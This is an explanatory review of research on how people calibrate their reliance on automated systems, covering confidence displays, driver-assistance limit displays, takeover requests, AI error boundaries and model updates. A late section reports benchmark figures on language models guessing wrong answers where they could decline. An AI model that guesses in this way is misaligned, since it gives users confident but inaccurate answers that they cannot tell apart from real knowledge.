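w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

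With γ = 0.71, a value estimated for Americans, 90% feels like 79% and 10% feels like 17%. The drone operator, whose threshold is 80%, might therefore reject labels marked 90% that she should accept.

Their remedy is to distort the display in the opposite direction. When the true probability is 79%, the display shows a figure in the low nineties. They tested this with 150 people who decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, and 175 who decided whether to approve loans. Correcting the calibration alone barely changed how closely people's decisions followed the forecasts. When the calibrated scores were also distorted, decisions followed them significantly more closely than with calibration alone. People's stated trust was about the same in either case.

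Nizri and colleagues found that people followed the forecast more closely, but did not show that they made better choices about the weather. The distorted figures are also false if taken literally. An operator who keeps a tally will find that labels marked "93%" are right only 79% of the time, and one who applies an exact threshold will accept labels that she should reject. Fregosi and colleagues warn against deliberate exaggeration because their participants accepted wrong advice more often when it came with high confidence.

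Words avoid false precision but don't show the threshold. Fregosi and colleagues chose "high", "medium" and "low" partly because earlier studies disagreed on whether 75% was high or medium. The Air Force laboratory's green border has a built-in threshold of 80%, which would suit the assembly-line payoffs but not a task in which a wrong label could lead to a military strike. Colours are quick to read, so they suit tasks in which every decision has the same stakes, but the operator also needs the number when the stakes vary.

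### The cost of false warnings

In the three-bin example, the corrected scores serve as warnings against accepting the 50 labels in the two lower bins. Of these labels, 17 are wrong and 33 are right, so about two in three warnings are false. Refusing the labels is still better, because accepting all 50 would gain 33 × 4 = 132 cents and lose 17 × 16 = 272 cents. If a wrong label cost only 4 cents, the operator would earn more by ignoring the warnings.

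A signal can therefore be useful even if a high share of its warnings are false, but the operator may not think so. Each false warning wastes her effort, and she may not notice the errors that the signal helps her avoid. If she can't check a label, she may also rely on her own worse judgement instead, as the people with the logic puzzles did.

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) proposes an indicator that would spare operators this weighing-up by marking each opinion in a team, human or machine, as one to trust or distrust. It uses a contextual bandit, a program that learns by trial which choice brings the greatest reward in given circumstances. The program takes the facts of the case and everyone's opinions, estimates the best answer, and marks the opinions that match that answer as trustworthy. On stored data from three earlier sets of decisions,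 following the indicator would have raised the total reward by 10% to 38%.

Henrique and Santos did not test the indicator on people making live decisions. In effect, it gives the operator a second answer, and the operator would need to know when the indicator fails. It also has to learn from the outcomes of past decisions, which the drone operator may never find out if nobody inspects the vehicle.

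If a warning doesn't show the cause of a low score, the operator also has to guess how to get a better picture. Flying closer to the road may help if fog is lowering the score, but not if the lens is dirty.

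## Displays of the conditions that limit a machine

A display can remove this guesswork by showing the condition that limits the machine. The drone operator's screen might read "visibility 600 metres, labels reliable down to 400 metres". The first figure is task context and the second is performance information. With both, she can see visibility falling towards 400 metres and fly lower or call up a second sensor while the labels are still reliable.

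Most tests of such displays with people have used driving simulators, because driver assistance has limits that engineers can state precisely.

### Drawing the limits of cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed until the car comes up behind a slower one, then slows the car to keep a set gap. It brakes only moderately, and heavy rain can hide the car ahead from its radar. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, designed a display of both limits. They modelled the cruise control on a 2004 Mercedes-Benz system that used at most a third of the car's braking power, slowing it by up to 0.28 g (about 2.7 metres per second squared).

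The display showed one yellow shape, whose position and size depended on three quantities. The last column of the table gives their values for a car travelling at 30 metres per second, 45 metres behind a car travelling at 20 metres per second.

| Part of the shape | Quantity | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical position | Time headway | distance / own speed | 1.5 seconds |
| Height | Inverse of the time to collision | closing speed / distance | 0.22 per second (4.5 seconds to collision) |
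| Width | Closing speed | own speed − speed of the car ahead | 10 metres per second |

The shape was a triangle, like a yield sign, when the driver was gaining on the car ahead or matching its speed, and a trapezoid when that car was pulling away. Fixed dashed lines marked the limits of the cruise control. When the shape grew past them, the driver's car needed more braking than the system could provide.

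A driver needs to see both distance and closing speed because the limit depends on the two together. If the car ahead holds its speed, the steady braking needed to avoid hitting it is

(closing speed)² / (2 × distance).

In the example this is 100 / 90, or 1.1 metres per second squared, which is 0.11 g and well within the limit. If the closing speed were 16 metres per second at the same distance, the car would need 0.29 g, slightly more than the system can provide. A driver who sees the shape growing towards the lines can brake before that happens.

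The display used colour for the radar, fading the shape from yellow to grey as the rain got heavier. When the radar lost the car ahead, the shape froze, then jumped to its new position when the radar recovered.

### Braking, collisions and reliance

Seppelt and Lee tested the display in a simulator with 24 drivers, half of whom had it. Each person did a 20-minute drive with spells of heavy traffic and another with spells of rain, once with cruise control available and once without. Up to 44 failures could occur in each drive, but only while the system was on. In traffic, the car ahead braked too hard for the system to handle. In rain, the radar dropped out for between half a second and five seconds, and the driver's car sped up.

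In traffic, drivers without the display took longer to brake as the failures got worse. Drivers with it braked sooner, at a headway of about 1.5 seconds however severe the failure was. They had no collisions, while the other group had five. The collisions are weaker evidence than the braking results. The paper gives a p value of 0.025 for them, but its test is unreliable for so few events. If the display made no difference, five independent collisions would all fall in the same group about one time in 16.

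The paper also concludes that the display led drivers to rely on cruise control more appropriately, but the evidence for this is weaker. When the system was working normally, both groups used it about two-thirds of the time. Seppelt and Lee classified 163 occasions on which drivers took over from it as safe or unsafe, based mainly on how close the car ahead had come. The group with the display made 38 safe takeovers and the other group made 27, a difference that could be due to chance. Each group made 49 unsafe ones. The clearest sign of better reliance is that drivers with the display made nine of the 11 takeovers that occurred before the car ahead braked hardest. Almost all of those 11 were in traffic.

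In rain, the display did not significantly improve drivers' responses to failures. Many drivers had already switched the cruise control off, so they met few failures. Seppelt and Lee also think the fading colour made it harder to notice when the shape had frozen, which was the actual sign of a radar failure. Rain is also a less certain sign of failure than hard braking by the car ahead, which drivers can see and which always exceeds the system's limit. Rain only makes a radar failure more likely, so even a perfect display of the rain could not tell the driver whether the radar would fail.

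Drivers in both groups were also slow to start using the system again. They used it less in the second half of each spell of rain or traffic than in the first, although the failures were equally severe in both halves.

It is hard to say how much of the benefit in traffic came from seeing the machine's limits, because the shape also made the gap to the car ahead easier to judge. Drivers who had it kept a more consistent distance even when driving without cruise control. The experimenters pointed out the dashed lines but did not explain what they meant. As in the Mars landing experiments, people may have done better because they understood the situation better. A third group with the shape but no lines would have helped separate the two explanations.

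The display did not seem to overload drivers. Those who had it answered questions about restaurants faster than drivers without it (2.9 seconds against 4.1 in rain), and no less accurately. But the questions were spoken, so they did not compete with the display for visual attention.

Forty-four failures in 20 minutes is far more than any real driver would meet. Seppelt and Lee think the experiment may therefore understate the benefit, since people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. It could also overstate the benefit, because drivers who rarely see the shape cross the lines may stop looking at it.

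### Continuous displays and warnings

The 2006 experiment compared the display with no display, but many systems already warn drivers when a crash is near. *Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) more usefully compared continuous information with warnings. In a simulator study with 48 drivers, some got separate warnings from the cruise control and others got continuous information about how close it was to its limits. Drivers with continuous information relied on the cruise control more appropriately, acted before failures more often and understood the system better. In a second experiment, visual and sound displays worked better together than either did alone.

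The gain in understanding is valuable because drivers can still use it in a car that has no such display. A warning appears only at the limit, while a continuous display also shows drivers the many ordinary moments when the system works well, so they can learn where the limit lies.

These displays combine performance information with some internal explanation. Seppelt (2009), in *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, describes the aim as giving operators information about a system's purpose, process and performance together. For instance, the braking limit is a fact about how cruise control works, but the display shows it as a boundary on the road, which drivers can use without following the system's reasoning.

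### Displays of a car's uncertainty

Other researchers have shown drivers a single level of uncertainty for the whole automated system. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, a 2013 simulator study, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed some drivers a symbol of an uncertain face when the situation was unclear. When the automation failed, these drivers had more time left before a potential collision. They also knew more about the system's fallibility and gave it higher trust ratings.

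*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) describes another experiment from 2013, in which Helldin and colleagues displayed uncertainty as a row of seven bars. Drivers who saw the bars spent more time looking away from the road and doing other tasks than drivers without them, but they took over faster when they had to. If the bars are accurate, this is the ideal result, because drivers focus on the road only when the car can't cope.

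Kunze and colleagues found a less favourable balance in their own experiment. They had 34 people ride in a simulated automated car on a motorway at 70 miles per hour while doing a visual search task on a tablet. Fog cut visibility in four steps from over 1,000 metres to about 90. Only one of the two groups saw a display of the car's "heartbeat", which rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as visibility fell. The screen flashed red at each increase. After about 20 minutes, in the thickest fog, the car failed once. A takeover request, which signals the driver to resume control, came seven seconds before the car would have hit a stopped vehicle.

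| Measure at the takeover | With heartbeat | Without | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first response | 2.09 seconds | 2.36 seconds | No |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 seconds | 1.64 seconds | Yes (p = 0.032) |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² | Yes (p = 0.010) |

The display did not make drivers react measurably faster, but those who had it took over with more room to spare and swerved less sharply, probably because they were already watching the road. The cars were travelling at 70 miles per hour, which put the stopped vehicle about 220 metres away when the request came. That was more than twice the visibility, so drivers probably could not see it yet. Those with the heartbeat display had shifted about 22% of their viewing time from the tablet to the road when the fog thickened. They had also done better on a surprise test midway through the drive,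 which asked what was happening around the car.

Drivers without the display could see the same fog through the windscreen, but their trust ratings did not follow the visibility, and they did not look at the road more as it got worse. Task context alone was not enough to make them adjust, perhaps because nobody had told them that fog affected the car's abilities. Among drivers with the display, trust ratings rose and fell with visibility. But these drivers knew what the heartbeat meant and may partly have been repeating the number on the screen, so their eye movements are better evidence than their ratings.

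The display had considerable drawbacks. People with it spent about 12% of their time looking at it before the takeover request. They completed fewer search tasks than the other group even in clear weather, reported more effort, and disliked having to check for changes. The failure also occurred exactly when the display showed the most uncertainty. A failure in clear weather, with the heart at a calm 50, would have tested whether the display can make people careless.

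Designers have tried to make these displays less demanding. Kunze's doctoral thesis (2019) reports that a display for peripheral vision needed fewer glances and less effort than the earlier visual display. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) evaluates three designs that show uncertainty on a head-up display, where drivers are also doing another activity, to guide their eyes back to the road. Evidence on longer use is harder to get. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) followed 50 people for three days, but the participants watched videos of driving and rated safety, trust and workload, so the study cannot show how they would have taken over control of a car.

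Like a confidence score, a heartbeat of 140 does not show its cause, although drivers in this experiment could at least see the fog. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) gives some reason to prefer fuller information. Participants chose the best uninhabited vehicle for a job with the help of automated advice. They used the advice more accurately when they were given more insight into the automation, but not when they were given its confidence. This is only indirect support for displays of conditions, because "transparency" can include reasons as well as limits.

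### What drivers know about the limits

Such displays are more useful when drivers don't already know what their cars can handle, and older evidence suggests that many didn't. Seppelt and Lee cite a 1995 study in which drivers approaching a stopped queue failed to step in because they believed that the cruise control would deal with it. In a later study for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, early adopters of adaptive cruise control made few critical errors and had come to trust the system more with experience, but only two of them understood that the one in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles. Assistance systems have changed since then, so neither study establishes what owners know today, but the second shows that people can use a system regularly without discovering an important limit.

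In 2019 the problem was still serious enough for Kunze and colleagues to model the stopped vehicle in their study on recent real crashes. Their participants received a takeover request, but a driver whose car does not detect the obstacle gets none and has to already know the car's limit or notice the danger unaided.

Much of the more recent research on takeover requests concerns their timing and form. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants first learned about the system's abilities and boundaries. During the drive, they heard three beeps and the words "Please Take Over!" seven seconds before a collision. The request did not identify which boundary the car had reached. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) varies how much time drivers have and whether the request appears on a head-up display or a lower screen.

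*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) adds information about risk to a basic takeover request made up of a buzzer and text. For example, as the car approaches roadworks, the request may include a warning about vehicles behind. This helps the driver with the next manoeuvre, but a driver who wants to predict the next request needs to be told about the roadworks.

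*Buzz Buzz* (2026) separates signals about road conditions from requests to take over driving. The road-condition signals use only touch, and keep drivers informed while the car drives itself and they do something else. Takeover requests usually combine sound with a visual message, so drivers are less likely to mistake a touch-only signal for one. A driver who confused the two might grab the wheel whenever the road got worse or, more dangerously, treat a real request as routine information.

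### Rough terrain and remote driving

At least some experiments with drivers have tested the displays for cars. The case for showing the limits of spacecraft and of robots on rough ground still rests mostly on design proposals.

A remote operator has to judge whether a robot can cross the ground ahead without getting damaged or stuck. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains why the operator and the robot often disagree. The robot combines measurements of slope, roughness and ground type with a model of its own grip and stability, while the operator sees an incomplete and delayed picture. She may refuse ground that the robot could cross easily, or overrule its warning because similar ground was fine before. According to the survey, experienced operators are better at predicting how a robot will behave on a given surface, while novices depend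 more on explicit feedback and are more cautious.

Feng and colleagues propose several measures of how well the two sides match. One compares the points at which each stops accepting the terrain:

1 − |h − r| / R

where h is the operator's threshold, r is the robot's, and R is the range used for scaling. (The measure is 0 if the formula gives a negative number.) If the operator accepts slopes up to 15 degrees, the robot accepts them up to 25, and the range is 40 degrees, the result is 0.75. Another measure is the share of the robot's terrain displays that the operator interprets correctly. That one would suit a test of a limit display particularly well, because a red patch on a map is useless if she takes it to mean "steep" when it means "unknown".

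Agreement between the operator and the robot is a risky goal by itself. Both might accept a 25-degree slope of loose gravel when the robot starts to slide at 15 degrees, and the measure of agreement would still be a perfect 1. The survey also calls for measures of results, such as collisions and time taken. These have to come first, because judging the terrain correctly matters more for an operator than agreeing with the robot.

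### Setting the limits of a spacecraft

In the driving studies, people could see a limit but not change it. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, describe STARS, a US Air Force research programme in which the operator would also set the limits. STARS trained neural networks to steer a satellite as it inspects or docks with another. Separate software, called run time assurance, checks each of the network's commands before the satellite carries it out.

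The engineers write every safety requirement as a function h of the satellite's state that must stay at or above zero. To enforce a minimum separation, for example, h could be the distance to the other satellite minus that minimum. The program passes a safe command unchanged. In one version, it replaces an unsafe command with the closest command that satisfies the requirements, and it restricts the satellite more tightly as h approaches zero.

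In a simplified example with invented numbers, the minimum separation is 50 metres, and each second the satellite may close at most a tenth of its distance beyond that minimum. It may approach at up to 1 metre per second at 60 metres, but only 0.2 at 52 metres. If the network commands 3 metres per second at 60 metres, the program cuts this to 1 without needing any information about why the network commanded 3.

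On the proposed screen, the operator can switch constraints on and off, set their values, and drag them into order of priority. Help cards explain each constraint with a picture, and a timeline is meant to show when and why the program intervened. The operator can also choose between networks trained with different priorities, such as saving fuel or saving time, or override them all with scripted commands. The team had hoped to let operators change the balance between mission goals during a flight, but the method was not mature enough to include.

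The timeline could show an operator how often the safety program intervenes, which the list of constraints does not. Hobbs and colleagues found that networks in training came to depend on the safety program to rescue them in risky situations unless each rescue carried a penalty. An operator who saw frequent interventions would therefore have a reason to try a different network.

None of this shows that operators would make better decisions. The screens are mock-ups that the team developed with members of the US Space Force, and the team left studies of their effectiveness to future work. The constraints also protect only against the dangers they describe, so a network in a situation unlike its training could stay within every limit and still waste the mission by drifting. An operator who can switch off a constraint, or give it the wrong value, needs to understand what it protects.

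Good principles do not guarantee a good display. In *Application of ecological interface design to driver support systems*, Lee, Hoffman and colleagues used the design approach behind the cruise control display and warned that nobody can anticipate how drivers will perceive and respond to the results. The faded triangle in the rain, for example, was a sensible idea on paper but hid the signal that mattered.

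### Crowding, blind spots and combined limits

The safety program in STARS enforces 14 constraints at once. A screen with 14 moving gauges would be hard to watch, and most of them would be far from their limits most of the time. The display could show only the constraint closest to its limit, but the operator would then see less of how the others are changing. A review by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group found that some transparency seemed to improve operators' performance but that too much could reduce it. It found no clear answer on how much or what type to provide. Kunze found that workload rose when a display separated the uncertainties of a car's different functions, and designed an augmented-reality display to reduce the increase.

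A display also cannot show a condition that nothing measures. The cruise control's shape on the display depended on the same radar as the cruise control itself. If a radar system ignores stopped vehicles, a display fed by it may look the same in front of a stationary lorry as on an empty road. The simulator avoided part of this problem because the experimenters controlled the rain and knew when the radar had failed. A real car would need an independent measurement, such as a rain sensor or a camera that checks the radar. *Detection of new in-path targets by drivers* describes a radar-style display that partly solves the problem by showing where the cruise control has detected vehicles. A driver who looks at both the road and the display can work out when the system has missed a lorry.

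Separate gauges can mislead when conditions combine. For example, a car 45 metres behind another and closing at 14 metres per second must slow down at 0.22 g to avoid a collision, which is within the cruise control's limit of 0.28 g. On an 8% downhill slope, gravity reduces that limit by about 0.08 g, to 0.20 g. Separate gauges for closing speed and slope could both read "safe" even though the cruise control could not brake hard enough to avoid a collision.

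Engineers can correct this example because the physics of braking is simple, and the single shape in Seppelt and Lee's display already combined distance with closing speed. They have no similar formula for how fog and worn lane markings together affect a camera. Seppelt and Lee simulated rain and heavy traffic on separate drives, and Kunze and colleagues varied only fog, so neither experiment shows how drivers would cope if conditions neared two of the machine's limits at once.

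## Limits that are complex, changing or untested

A warning such as "unreliable in fog" is easy to use because it names one condition that the operator can see, and it stays true until somebody changes the software. Many machines make errors that follow rules with more conditions, or that follow a rule only some of the time. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues used their assembly-line game, with its gains of 4 cents and losses of 16 cents, to measure how well people learn such rules.

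### Learning when an adviser is wrong

Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes came down the line, and an AI adviser called Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. The researchers chose at random which objects were defective, so workers could not learn to recognise one. They could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, using the result they saw after each round.

People learned as the rounds went by, and their earnings got closer to those of an ideal player who knew the error boundary from the start. Each condition had 25 workers, but Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. Some of those dropped may have tried hard and failed to find the rule, so the results probably make learning look easier than it is.

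An error boundary is parsimonious if a short rule describes it. "Marvin errs on red squares" combines two facts. "Marvin errs on red squares and on small circles" contains two such combinations, and workers earned less when they had to learn a rule like this. The researchers varied the features between workers but kept the form of the rule the same, so the result doesn't depend on colour being easier to notice than size. A medical program's errors might follow a similar rule, such as failing on older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure.

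However, workers earned more with a longer rule when it was a single combination containing more facts, such as "small red squares" instead of "red squares". Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors being more specific. People who haven't learned a rule also lose less money when it covers fewer objects, so earnings are an imperfect measure of what people knew.

Workers generally did worse when they could see more features of each object. If every feature has two possible values, three features allow 12 rules that combine two facts, and six features allow 60. A fuller display therefore gives the operator more wrong rules to eliminate. Bansal and colleagues advise developers to weigh the accuracy a machine gains from each extra feature against the harm to people's understanding of its errors.

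Stochasticity is how far the errors depart from the rule. The next table shows the four versions the researchers tested, with the average result of accepting a label under the game's payoffs.

| Marvin wrong when the rule applies | Marvin wrong otherwise | Accepting when the rule applies | Accepting otherwise | Workers making the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
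| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | Stayed near 50% |

In every row, the best policy is to refuse the label when the rule applies and accept it otherwise. Workers found this policy when errors occurred only where the rule applied, although the exceptions made them slower to trust Marvin. When errors also occurred where the rule didn't apply, workers hardly improved. About one in seven of the labels they should have accepted was wrong, and each wrong one cost them 16 cents, so even a worker who had found the right rule kept seeing evidence against it. She also had little to gain by following it.

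A person can't tell from a few dozen rounds whether a machine is right 85% or 75% of the time, even though only the first figure is above the 80% threshold for accepting. A tester with enough cases can measure the figure, which is a strong reason to give operators test results instead of leaving them to learn from experience. Bansal and colleagues did not give any group such a figure, so their experiment does not show how much it would have helped.

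### Rules that are too broad or too narrow

One worker's decisions show how a person arrives at a rule. She could see three features of each object, and Marvin mislabelled small circles of any colour. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles. This rule was too narrow, and she kept accepting wrong labels on small blue circles until she learned to override those as well. She then accepted a wrong label on a small red circle again before working out that colour was irrelevant. From about round 45 she made very few mistakes.

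A worker can also make the opposite mistake and override Marvin on every small object. This rule is too broad, but it often leads to smaller losses than one that is too narrow. Under the game's payoffs, a worker can reject up to four correct labels for each error she avoids without a net loss, so a broad rule is safer while she is still learning.

An overly broad rule is harder to correct outside the game, where people may not see the result of each decision as the worker did after every round. A drone operator who refuses every label in mist and never finds out what the vehicles were gets no evidence that the labels were usually right, so she could go on refusing them for years. If her rule is too narrow, she will accept some wrong labels, but at least some of those errors will come to light.

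### When an update moves the errors

Even a perfectly learned rule about where a machine performs well can be relied on only for the version it was learned on. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. The program is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but errs on elderly patients. If she goes on trusting it on those patients, she may make worse decisions about them than before.

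To measure this problem, the researchers define the compatibility of an update as

(cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right).

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. If the doctor's program had 1,000 patients, the old version would be right on 950 and the new one on 980. If all 20 of the new version's errors are on patients the old version got right, the compatibility score is 930 / 950, or about 0.98, which is high. But if 100 of the patients are elderly and all 20 errors are among them, the new version is wrong on one in five elderly patients, a group for whom the doctor has learned to trust the program. Like overall accuracy, the score is an average, so users also need to know where the new errors are.

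The researchers tested the effect of updates in the assembly-line game. After 75 of 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers the update was compatible, meaning that it introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin had erred on all blue squares and now erred only on small ones. For other workers, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. Workers with the compatible update did better than workers with no update, but those with the incompatible one did worse, even though Marvin had become more accurate.

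This follows from the payoffs. A worker who knows the old rule accepts the 80% of labels that are right and earns 3.2 cents a round on average. In the worst case, every error of the new version falls on objects whose labels she has learned to trust. Out of 100 labels, she accepts 65 right ones and 15 wrong ones, and earns 260 − 240 = 20 cents, or 0.2 cents a round. Once she has learned the new rule, she earns 3.4 cents a round, only 0.2 cents more than before the update. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the update raises her earnings only if she learns the new rule in fewer than five.

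Ordinary training does little to prevent such updates. The researchers trained classifiers to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was always better overall, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version got wrong 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. An update that doesn't reduce accuracy can score that low only if the old version was right in at most about five cases in eight. Such an update to a more accurate machine would upset fewer of its users' expectations, but it could still upset them for an important group of cases, as with the elderly patients.

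Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the longer version of the same work, propose a remedy. Training normally adjusts a classifier to make a penalty for errors, L, as small as possible. They replace it with

L + λ × D

where D is the same penalty, counted only on examples that the old version got right, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 2, a mistake on one of those examples counts three times. Developers could usually raise compatibility some way without losing much accuracy, but beyond that they had to give up more and more of it. An update that fixes serious errors may be worth having even if it brings new ones, and then somebody has to tell the users what has changed.

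### Performance that does not follow difficulty

General-purpose language models, and the agents that developers build from them, make all these problems worse. A user can ask for almost anything, so there are far more features to consider than shape, colour and size. Developers also release new versions several times a year.

People can't judge a language model by the difficulty of what it has done, as they tend to judge other people. Someone who can solve a hard equation can presumably add up a bill, but language models fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at others that people find very hard. Researchers call this a "jagged frontier". Some older models, for example, could summarise huge amounts of text but miscounted the letters in common words. More recently, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November 2026 commentary by thezvi, describes OpenAI's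 GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wants. This is one writer's judgement, but if it is right, a user who tested the model on hard problems with clear instructions would learn little about how it handles a vague request.

Performance can also depend on a condition that the user never sees. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own supporting software and 62.7% with the standard software on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system learns to handle unfamiliar puzzle environments. Someone who read only the first score and then used the model with different software would know only how it performed under conditions different from her own.

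Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people react when a tool fails at easy tasks. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on each of eight new diagrams, knowing they would win 50 cents if it succeeded. A random price decided whether they got to use it, so their best strategy was to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

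| Failures seen out of ten | Average bid | Bid that matches the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

As expected, people bid less after seeing more errors, but the drop was much smaller than the difference in reliability justified. The last column assumes that the tool keeps failing at the same rate. Participants had to write their own instructions, so they may also have bid low because they doubted their ability to get the right diagram.

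Anthis and colleagues predicted that failures on simple diagrams would discourage people more than failures on complex ones. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Failures on simple diagrams lowered people's ratings of how useful AI is to them by slightly more (p = 0.036), so people may have noticed that these failures were odd without lowering their bids.

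To explain this, the researchers distinguish between how well a tool's limits match what people expect (alignment) and how sure people are of where those limits lie (clarity). A calculator is very unlike a person, but people know what it can do and rely on it happily. In both conditions of the experiment, errors depended on the diagram's complexity, so the limits were about equally clear. Language models may be harder to use mainly because their limits are unclear, which this experiment did not test. Anthis and colleagues suggest a follow-up in which errors depend on something less obvious, such as unusual characters in the labels, or occur at random. They also suggest telling some participants the pattern, which would test performance information directly.

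The main comparison also averages the bids over simple and complex diagrams, so it shows how much people wanted to use the tool in general. It doesn't show whether they bid less for the kind of diagram they had seen it get wrong, which matters more for reliance. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors conference paper, notes that few earlier studies have compared different patterns of AI errors.

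### Guessing instead of declining

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess, or it can decline to answer, which warns the user when the warning is needed. AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 subjects, measures how often models do each. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explains that a model gains points for a right answer, loses as many for a wrong one, and keeps the same score if it declines. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right.

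This name is easy to misread, because a rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are wrong. Suppose two models each get 60 questions out of 100 right. The first guesses wrong on half of the other 40 and declines the rest, so 75% of its 80 answers are right. The second guesses wrong on only a tenth of them, so 94% of its 64 answers are right. Although both models get the same number of questions right, a user with the assembly-line payoffs should accept answers only from the second.

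Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, found in late October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50% of the questions it could not answer correctly, Gemini 4 Carbon on 11% and Gemini 4 Argon on 4%. In November it put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives Carbon's overall score as 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. Combined with the 11% guessing rate, this implies that out of 100 questions Carbon got about 59 right and 5 wrong, and declined the rest.

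Updates can raise or lower the rate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Two months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, it had risen by 14 points to 50% with Claude Opus 5, even though that model did better than Claude Opus 4.8 on the test as a whole. A user who had learned to treat an answer from the older Claude model as a sign that it knew would have had to revise that rule for the new one.

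These rates come from difficult factual questions, so they are weak evidence of how often a model makes mistakes when it writes a program or summarises a report. Users also can't tell from them which answers are guesses.

### A situation nobody has tested

The main argument for internal explanation is that it might help operators in situations nobody has tested. Stringham and colleagues point out that if a failure never appears in the test data, nobody can discover it from those data or teach it to users. But someone who understands how the machine works might still foresee it. Suppose the drone's software judges a vehicle's size by comparing it with the width of the road. An operator who knows this could expect trouble on an airfield, even if nobody has flown the drone over one.

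The argument requires that the operator has an accurate account of the process, that she can draw the right conclusion from it in the time she has, and that nothing else would have warned her. Critics can most easily attack the last requirement. An operator with a list of the tested conditions can see that airfields are not on it and stop relying on the labels, even if she has no idea why they might be wrong. An automatic detector of unfamiliar inputs might also prompt her to stop.

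How good this reply is depends on what happens when she stops. On average, accepting a label gains 3 cents in clear weather and loses 12 cents in fog. Suppose she thinks the software is equally likely to do as well over an airfield as it does in clear weather or as badly as it does in fog. The table shows her average result per label.

| What she does | If refusing costs nothing | If refusing loses 6 cents |
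|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | −4.5 cents | −4.5 cents |
| Refuses every label | 0 | −6 cents |
| Knows which case it is and acts accordingly | +1.5 cents | −1.5 cents |

If she can refuse at no cost, noticing that airfields are untested saves her 4.5 cents a label. Understanding the process can add at most 1.5 cents, by letting her use the software where it works. To gain anything from that understanding, she has to predict correctly more than 80% of the time whether the software will work, because she loses four times as much by trusting it when it fails as she earns by trusting it when it works.

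If refusing a label is costly, perhaps because there is no time for another look, noticing is not enough. Refusing every label is now worse than accepting every label. Perfect understanding is worth 3 cents a label, and imperfect understanding still helps her if her predictions are right a little more than 60% of the time. The case for internal explanation is therefore much stronger when an operator has no good alternative to the machine. Stringham and colleagues describe a similar open problem, in which users realise they should not use a language model but cannot do the task themselves.

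### Evidence on the argument and the reply

There is little evidence that operators can foresee failures from understanding a machine's process. Rismani and colleagues' experiment with the writing assistant comes closest to testing this. Knowing how the assistant worked did not help people catch errors. However, the explanation had left out the step that caused the errors, and the researchers did not set out to test an unfamiliar situation.

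An operator who knows how a machine reasons may also learn of a weakness without learning how serious it is. The workers in Zhang and colleagues' study knew that their classifier ignored marital status, but not that this hardly affected its accuracy. In the airfield example, an operator might know that the software uses the width of the road, but not whether it uses something else when there is no road.

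The evidence for explaining a machine's reasoning is better when the program is simple or when people have time to study the explanation. It comes from Paleja and colleagues' Minecraft robot and from the doctors who inspected the pneumonia model before use.

The reply depends on people noticing that a situation is untested, which is a weakness. In Kunze and colleagues' study, drivers without a display could see the fog thicken but did not watch the road more. Stringham and colleagues' participants sometimes applied a lesson to questions it did not fit, which is the same mistake as treating an untested case as a tested one. However, on questions that matched none of the lessons, their accuracy at predicting the model's failures rose from 0% to 63%. The lessons may have made them warier in general, but the study had no control group, and general wariness also leads people to refuse good answers.

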